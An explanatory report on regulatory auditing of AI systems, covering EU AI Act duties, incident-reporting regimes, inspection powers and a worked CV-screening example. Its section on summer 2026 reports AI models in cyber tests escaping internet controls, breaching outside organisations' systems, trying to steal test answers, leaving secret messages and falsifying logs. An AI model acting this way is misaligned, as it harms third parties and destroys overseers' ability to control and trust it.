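# Regulatory auditing and assurance of AI systems

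## What an AI audit regime consists of

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An audit regime provides what makes such audits worth relying on, including rules that set the criteria, legal powers to obtain evidence, people competent to assess it, and consequences for companies that fail. Governments have long run such regimes for toys, lifts, food and company accounts, but those for AI are recent and incomplete. The most extensive is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose duties take effect in stages.

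For example, a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The firm licenses the model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models. The tool scores each application and shows the highest scorers to a recruiter. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to screen forty thousand applications a year. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the software firm is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), an employer becomes a provider itself if it creates its own agent for sifting CVs or puts its brand on another company's high-risk system.

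### What there is to check, and who can check it

An audit of a supermarket's hiring software can examine the model, the product or the organisation. Tests of the model show how it behaves across many uses, for instance whether it rates identical CVs differently when only the name changes. Tests of the product cover everything the software firm added, including its instructions to the model, its scoring scale and the cut-off below which no human sees an application. An examination of the organisation covers how people manage and use the software, such as who signs off a new version and whether the supermarket's recruiters ever overrule a score. A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the others. For example, the model may treat names evenly while the firm's cut-off removes everyone with a two-year gap in employment.

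Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means judging the whole by examining only one part. They want auditors of frontier developers to examine the entire company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, partly because a model can do harm even if the developer only uses it internally. They also argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. That condition is hard for the maker of a CV tool to meet, because it cannot order an audit of its supplier.

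The software firm, the supermarket, a hired auditor or the state can do the checking. The software firm knows its tool best but also wants to sell it. The supermarket sees what happens to real applicants and has some bargaining power before it signs the contract, but it normally cannot inspect how the product works. A hired auditor is more detached and has experience of other companies' systems, but depends on the client for access and usually for the fee. The state can demand information that the others have to request, but it needs to find staff who can understand it.

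Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because private firms can pay more and grow faster than government agencies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify products, such as UL Solutions, so they are partly arguing for their own trade. The paper's criticism of self-checking is harder to discount, because the people at a developer who judge whether a system is ready face pressure to approve it in time for the launch.

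### The vocabulary of checking

Evaluation is the broadest term. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. For example, the software firm conducts an evaluation when it runs ten thousand old CVs through its tool and records how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters. This counts as an evaluation even if nobody has decided what rate of agreement is good enough and no independent party was present.

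In an audit, an outside examiner gathers evidence from records, interviews and tests, then reports whether a firm meets a stated rule. The audit may include verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the firm's claim that it retests its AI tool after every update.

Assurance is the justified confidence that this work produces, and the term also refers to the work itself. An auditor who ran the tests can offer more of it than one who only read the firm's test report. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to specify how much assurance an audit provides. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the top the auditor can rule out material deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

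In certification, a certifier states in writing that a product or organisation meets a particular standard, and often lets the holder display a mark. The supermarket's purchasing manager will probably never read an audit report but can look for a certificate. However, the certificate covers only the version the certifier examined, and the software firm may change the tool a week later.

Conformity assessment and market surveillance are terms from EU product law, and they differ mainly in timing. Conformity assessment comes before sale and is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. It need not involve an outsider, but for some systems it is carried out by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to do so. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently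 the only listed high-risk use that notified bodies assess. The software firm therefore assesses its own CV tool.

In market surveillance, national authorities check products that are already on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets the rules for products in general. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, explains that the authorities' powers over AI systems include requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines. The CV tool may therefore already be sorting real applicants when an outsider first examines it under the Act.

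### The chain from requirement to sanction

Brundage and colleagues hold that safety and security at frontier developers need standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do. In practice, producing that evidence takes several steps. The full chain consists, in order, of a requirement, data from use, access, a test, a judgement, publication and a sanction.

The requirement has to be specific enough that a tool can fail it. "The tool must be fair" gives a tester nothing to measure. Suppose instead that the rule requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the tool forwards 40 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 28 of every 100 from another, the ratio is 28/40, or 0.7, and the tool fails. Promises that companies make about themselves have to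 be specific too. Brundage and colleagues see little value in verifying a claim as vague as "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

When a requirement is definite, the examiner knows which data to look for. The data should come from actual use, because the people who apply to a supermarket will differ from those in the software firm's test set. Often the data do not exist. An employer that never recorded applicants' ethnicity cannot compute the ratio, and data-protection law restricts the collection of such details. The 2026 amendment eased this restriction slightly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extended that permission to deployers, though it does not oblige the supermarket to look for bias.

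Data from use can show that something is wrong but seldom show why. To find out, the examiner needs access to the tool and perhaps to the model beneath it. With black-box access, the examiner can submit CVs and read the scores, which is enough to reproduce a pattern under controlled conditions. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the model's internal workings, which may help to trace the cause. The kind of access determines which tests are possible, and a test yields a measurement, for example that the same CV scores four points lower on average when the name suggests a foreign origin.

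Someone must then judge whether four points breaks the rule, whether the sample was large enough and whether the firm's explanation holds up, and must be free to decide against the firm. Publishing the judgement informs people outside the process, including other employers considering the tool and applicants who might sue. The sanction, which may be a fine or an order to correct or withdraw the product, gives the firm a reason to take the requirement seriously from the start. Publication and sanction can coincide. Under the amended Act, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

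Each link depends on the one before, so an audit regime is fragile. Food safety has more redundancy. Brundage and colleagues describe how farmers, processing plants and government inspectors each test milk separately and by different methods, so contamination that one of them misses may well be caught by the next. Even so, melamine in Chinese baby formula put thousands of infants in hospital in 2008. Without data from use, a laboratory tests the tool on CVs unlike any that a supermarket would receive, and even a careful, promptly published judgement is then about the wrong thing. Without access, the auditor can only repeat the firm's own figures, which is arguably worse than no audit because readers will trust the figures more. If no sanction follows, the firm can read a damning report and release the next version unchanged.

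### Two older models

Most of the AI Act's procedures come from product safety regulation. A manufacturer selling in the EU tests its product, typically against harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Products that meet them are presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer also keeps technical documentation, declares that the product complies, attaches the CE mark and accepts legal responsibility if the product proves unsafe. For riskier goods, a notified body reviews the design and runs tests. Market surveillance authorities spot-check products on sale and can order recalls. Private laboratories also play a large part elsewhere. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. But commercial incentives alone have rarely been enough, and Brundage and colleagues observe that full participation has often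 required a legal mandate. This approach suits products that don't change after they leave the factory, such as kettles, but a CV tool can change whenever its maker edits the instructions or the supplier updates the model. The Act's drafters tried to allow for this with post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how its system performs in use, and with a category of "substantial modification" for unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.

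Financial audit starts from the organisation. A company draws up its accounts, and an outside firm examines the records behind them and gives an opinion. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which means more confidence than "limited" assurance but less than certainty. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, established by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Auditing the organisation can answer questions that product testing cannot, such as whether the software firm really investigates complaints. However, the company under examination usually pays the auditor, and the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when the auditor's mandate is narrower. Accountants call this difference the expectations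 gap, and for AI it could be wide. A rejected applicant who hears that the CV tool passed its audit will assume that it treated her fairly, when the auditor may have confirmed only that the firm followed its own written procedure.

### The AI Act's categories and timetable

The AI Act sorts systems by risk into four categories, according to Marcelin. It bans systems that pose unacceptable risks and sets detailed requirements for those that pose high risks. Where there are transparency risks, people must be told that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. The fourth category is minimal risk. General-purpose models have separate rules. Models classed as posing systemic risk, either because of their capabilities or because the Commission has designated them, are subject to additional requirements such as model evaluation and risk assessment.

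The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. First, the AI can be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, that falls under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Lifts and toys are examples of such products. Second, the AI can have a use listed in Annex III, which groups these uses into eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

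The CV tool falls under the employment entry, which expressly covers the filtering of job applications, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. This holds even if a recruiter is involved, because the Commission considers that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for listed systems that pose little risk, for instance because their output hardly affects the final decision. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. A tool whose scores determine which applications a recruiter sees is unlikely to qualify.

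The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk dates and left most of the others alone.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-made content by generative systems launched before August 2026 |
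| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The European Union's legislators postponed the requirement by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for products. They explained in the amendment's preamble that technical standards and guidance were late, and that member states were late in setting up the required national authorities.

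Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that the AI Office has had powers over general-purpose models since then, and national market surveillance authorities have had powers over AI systems, with various exceptions. Under one exception, the AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. An independent firm, not the frontier developer, sells this CV tool, so a national authority supervises it.

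That authority can already enforce the Act, but the high-risk duties against which it would judge a CV tool do not apply until December 2027. Data-protection law already applies. Some tools will be exempt for longer, because the high-risk duties will bind a system already on the market before the deadline only once its design changes significantly. A single unit lawfully sold before then also exempts later units of the same type and model, so a firm that makes its first sale in November 2027 could go on selling that design without a conformity assessment. Software makers change their products often, so much will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of the design's age.

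## How regulators collect data on AI systems in use

The national authority that supervises the CV tool cannot watch a supermarket screen its applicants, so it learns about the tool's use through five routine channels: a public register, automatic logs, the provider's post-market monitoring, mandatory incident reports, and complaints from applicants and staff. Regulators of cars and medical devices have used some of these channels for years, and their experience shows how much information never reaches the regulator.

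### Registers and logs

Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, the software firm must register itself and its tool in an EU database before putting the tool on the market. The entry states what the tool is for, roughly how it works, where it is on sale and how to use it. Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system must usually register their use as well, but private companies need not. An official could see in the database that the CV tool is on sale in Spain, but would find nothing about the supermarket or its forty thousand applications a year. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section closed to the public. The database will help authorities work out whom to question, but it will not hold error rates or figures on how many people each system affects. The registration duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

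A log is a record that a system writes automatically as it runs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs, and the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. They don't routinely send logs to regulators, so some may be gone by the time an official asks. If an applicant rejected in January first suspects discrimination in September, the employer may already have lawfully deleted January's logs. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, so the maker of a CV-screening tool has to decide which events to record. If the log stores each score but not the version of the model and instructions that produced it, no one can later reproduce the decision.

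Even a complete log helps only if someone reads it. In July 2026, the frontier developer Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of past tests of its models' hacking skills, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). It found three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but it searched them for such cases only after its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

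### Post-market monitoring

Article 72 requires the software firm to write a plan for monitoring its tool after sale, and to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. Much of the data has to come from the supermarket, which must monitor the tool according to the firm's instructions and tell the firm about risks it notices. The plan goes into the firm's technical documentation. The authority sees the results only if it asks for them, or if the firm finds a problem serious enough to require an incident report.

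The Act leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider. A good plan for the CV tool might commit the firm to computing impact ratios for its ten largest clients every quarter and investigating any below 0.8, while a weak plan might only commit it to reviewing complaints once a year. Under either plan, the supermarket can report how well the people it hired have performed, but nobody knows how the applicants the tool screened out would have done. A tool that wrongly rejects good candidates can therefore look fine in the monitoring data. The firm could narrow this gap by sending recruiters a random sample of low-scoring applications without the scores, but the Act does not specifically require that.

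California requires the largest frontier developers to send the state one kind of monitoring information without waiting for a request. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written in the bill's last week before the legislature, these larger companies must summarise for the Office of Emergency Services any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office receives the developer's conclusions, without the underlying data, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

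### Incident reports in four regimes

Incident reporting requires companies to disclose problems with their own products, so the rules have to define which problems they must report and how soon. The AI Act and SB 53 do this differently from each other and from two older American schemes for automated vehicles and medical devices.

| Regime | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
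| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; loss of control, or tampering with or theft of a model, that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger |
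| US crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Vehicle makers and operators to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash with the automation on within the previous 30 seconds and a death, a hospital case, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | 5 days; monthly for minor crashes of driverless systems |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturer to the Food and Drug Administration | Death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to; a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |

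The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the European scheme as an early warning system, which should let authorities spot harmful patterns while they are still small. The trigger for reporting is broad enough for this purpose because, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers infringements of fundamental rights and harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". A CV tool that marks down foreign names could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. But DLA Piper also reports wide criticism from industry that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the problem of how to apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly. Two companies with the same facts could in good faith disagree about whether to report.

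The fifteen-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A firm that never computes an impact ratio may never learn that its system discriminates, and so never report it. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but they put more pressure on a firm that has found a problem than on one that has avoided looking. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is supposed to prevent such avoidance, which is one reason a weak monitoring plan matters.

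Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make company lawyers less reluctant to send one.

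### What vehicle and device reports have shown

The American crash-reporting order dates from June 2021. It covers driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, and automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves. The safety administration published its first data a year later, covering about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. They reported another 130 involving automated driving systems, including 62 from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

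The agency warned readers not to rank companies by these numbers. Tesla's cars transmit data after a crash, so the company hears about many crashes that another maker would learn of only if a customer complained. The order also did not require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven.

The reports have nevertheless given investigators useful leads, even when there were too few to establish a crash rate. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after receiving four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

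Some companies have reported crashes late or incompletely. In 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

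The June 2025 amendment loosened the order. It gave companies five days to report serious crashes, up from one. Companies no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they had to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if the property damage exceeded $1,000. Part of the fall in crash totals after that month is therefore due to the new thresholds.

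Medical devices have a much older reporting scheme, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed for physical products. Hospitals report as well as manufacturers, and have ten working days to do so. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the agency's public database for reports about AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports for 823 devices, but nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices probably had problems that were not reported. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108. Another 148 reports did not contain enough information to tell.

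A nurse can easily see that a pump has broken, but when software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may learn of it two years later at another hospital. The doctors would then probably blame human error and not think to report the software. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In January 2026, however, it revised its guidance to leave more clinical decision software outside active regulation as a device, so fewer products are likely to generate reports.

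### The summer of 2026

OpenAI did not confirm its part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

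Anthropic announced its three cases on 30 July. Its models' instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. In September, OpenAI described six further cases of worrying behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, 2026). Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) also lists incidents at Google and Meta. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites a count in the tens of thousands, which must depend heavily on how one defines an incident.

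SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The law obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
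- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so deception was the only remaining ground for applying the law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says the breach fell outside the law partly because this happened during an evaluation. The law's wording leaves some room for argument, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to provoke models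 into deceiving it. Even if that argument succeeded, a lawyer would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

The definition was wider until the bill's final weeks, when its supporters accepted amendments to meet opponents' concerns. One amendment limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. This fits poorly with the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If companies have to report incidents only after harm occurs, the state doesn't learn about near misses that might have helped it prevent that harm. A spokesperson for the office defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was never supposed to make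 every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since tens of thousands of minor reports would overwhelm a small staff. But a rule covering any model that enters an outsider's computer system without permission would have included both companies' break-ins without including every failed test.

The public does not know how many reports the office has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the summary shows no incidents, readers will be unable to tell whether there were no reportable incidents or they went unreported.

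European law may reach further. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report it but may not require reports of future incidents. The EU has since questioned both companies, though it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In California, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's November recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but the legislature would still have to write the new definition.

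### Complaints and whistleblowers

Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, though the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Applicants can complain about the supermarket's tool only if they know it was used on them, and the supermarket will have to tell them once the high-risk duties apply. But a rejected applicant knows only her own result and cannot see that women score lower on average than men with the same experience. Complaints therefore tend to reveal blatant mistakes and miss small biases that affect thousands of people.

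The public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Reports must also explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and few outsiders would know enough to do so.

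Regulators can also learn from employees, who know far more about AI systems than outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press objects that this leaves out thousands of junior staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

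The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out in reply that California's older whistleblower law covers all employees who report any violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. This answers much of the objection. The older law would protect an engineer who revealed that her employer had failed to report a critical safety incident. But if she revealed a near miss that the company had no duty to report, she would need to point to another law the company had broken.

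The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group that includes contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff. An authority normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. Whistleblowers still risk their careers, so regulators cannot expect a steady flow of data from them.

### Estimating what nobody reported

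Because every channel misses incidents, the number of reports depends on how well a firm monitors its systems as well as how safe they are. Suppose firm A catches and reports 80% of its incidents, while firm B catches and reports only 20%. If A reports 40 incidents in a year and B reports 20, the true totals are 40 / 0.8 = 50 for A and 20 / 0.2 = 100 for B. B has twice as many incidents as A but reports half as many. A regulator that punished firms for high counts would encourage A to monitor less.

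In practice nobody knows what share of incidents each source catches. Regulators can estimate this by comparing two separate lists of the same kind of incident, a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose developers have reported 60 incidents, members of the public have reported 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers caught 12 of the public's 40 incidents, or 30%. If they also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. This is the same as multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap, 60 x 40 / 12. The lists contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 went unreported. With only 12 matches, the estimate is imprecise, and the usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 120 to 265.

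The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. This often fails because both developers and the public are more likely to report serious incidents. Suppose there were really 400 incidents, 100 serious and 300 minor. Developers report 40 serious and 20 minor incidents, while the public reports 28 and 12. If the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 40 x 28 / 100 = 11.2 serious incidents and 20 x 12 / 300 = 0.8 minor ones, or 12 in total. The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 200, half the true number. Estimating serious and minor incidents separately would recover the right total, but with so few minor matches the estimates would be very unstable.

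The estimate can also be too high if people go to the public portal mainly when a company has kept quiet, because the overlap will then be too small. Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same event also raises the estimate, and outsiders can't match reports using anonymised summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services could try matching them, since it receives both kinds of report through its portal. No method of this kind will find incidents that nobody was in a position to notice, which would have included two of Anthropic's three break-ins if the company had not searched its logs.

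Even an accurate count of incidents has to be divided by how much each system was used before the systems can be compared. Suppose customers used firm A's system 10 million times during the year and firm B's 50 million times. A's 50 incidents amount to 5 per million uses and B's 100 to 2 per million, so B now looks safer, although it still has the worse monitoring. Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, could therefore calculate that over 56.7 million miles the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Miles are an imperfect measure because a mile of motorway is safer than a mile of city streets, so the comparison has to allow for where the cars drove.

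SB 53 does not require incident reports to include any measure of use. For the CV tool, the obvious measure is the number of applications scored, which the software firm probably already knows if it charges per application.

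## How regulators compel information and inspect companies

Registers, logs and incident reports contain only what a company had to record or chose to send. If the authority supervising the CV tool suspects that the tool marks down CVs with foreign names, it will have to question the software firm. If the answers are poor, the authority may want to visit the firm's offices or examine the tool itself. The law generally requires stronger reasons for more intrusive steps.

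EU law divides these powers according to what the company makes. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office question the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model. The AI Office uses Article 75a, which the 2026 amendment added, for systems that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Article 75* also puts the AI Office in charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities, such as the one responsible for the CV tool, rely on Article 74 and the general law on product safety.

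| Power | Legal test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | None | None for silence |
| Simple request about a system (Article 75a) | The AI Office states its legal basis, purpose and deadline | None for silence; €7.5 million or 1% for a false or misleading reply |
| Binding decision about a system (Article 75a) | As above, and the company can go to court | €7.5 million or 1% for a false, incomplete or misleading reply |
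| Request about a model (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | €15 million or 3% for silence or for a false, incomplete or misleading reply |
| Inspection of premises (Article 75a) | Necessary for the AI Office's tasks; a judge's approval where national law requires it | Fines as for a binding decision; police can help inspectors to enter |
| Training data of a high-risk system (Article 74) | Relevant, and limited to what the authority needs | Each state sets its own; the Act caps most fines at €15 million or 3% |
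| Source code of a high-risk system (Article 74) | Necessary to assess conformity, and other methods have failed | As for training data |
| Access to a model (Article 92) | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | €15 million or 3% for refusing access |

These figures are maximums. The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, according to *Article 101* for models and Agent Liability EU for systems.

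### Asking questions

Before making any formal demand, the AI Office can ask a developer about its internal tests and safeguards in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Until August 2026 it could do little else with models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that from that month requests and, where necessary, model access "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

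The distinction between a simple request and a binding decision comes from EU competition law. Under Article 75a, a company may ignore a simple request, but any reply must be correct. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk up to €200 million if it misled the AI Office, but nothing if it stayed silent. A cautious lawyer might recommend silence, so the AI Office also needs the power to require an answer through a binding decision. If the company still refuses, Article 75c provides for penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company.

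Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. The office must then consider whether the request is proportionate and how to protect trade secrets, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025). A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

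### Entering premises and opening systems

An inspection lets officials see records that a company overlooked or chose not to mention. Under Article 75a, they can enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms while they work. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand the AI Office's case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data, including logs that the company could otherwise delete after six months.

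These powers apply only within the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. They also cover AI systems, not models as such. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the original Act gave the Commission no direct power to interview a model provider's staff or inspect its offices, whereas the EU's law on online platforms does. The amendment did not add such a power to Articles 91 and 92, so an inspector worried about a model would probably have to justify a visit by citing a product built on it.

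National authorities have some powers that are well suited to examining the CV tool. EU product law lets them inspect companies without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer those samples, and *Article 74* lets them inspect and acquire samples remotely. An official could pose as a small retailer, subscribe to the tool and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, without giving the software firm a chance to prepare.

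If the results looked bad, the authority could demand full access to the tool's documentation and its training and test data. To see the source code, it must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and the authority must already have exhausted tests and audits based on the firm's data and documents, or found them insufficient. No authority can meet the first condition for the CV tool until the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027.

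Even after an official obtains the source code, it may also fail to explain a biased score. A tool built on another company's model may consist largely of instructions and some code that sends each CV to that company, so the cause could lie in a model whose inner workings the software firm has never seen. Under Article 75, an authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

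The AI Office's power to examine a model is wider. *Article 92* requires it to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and to show either that the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient or that it is investigating systemic risks. It may then test the model itself or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what the Office can demand, including source code, model weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, because a developer that saw the testers' questions could train the model to answer them well.

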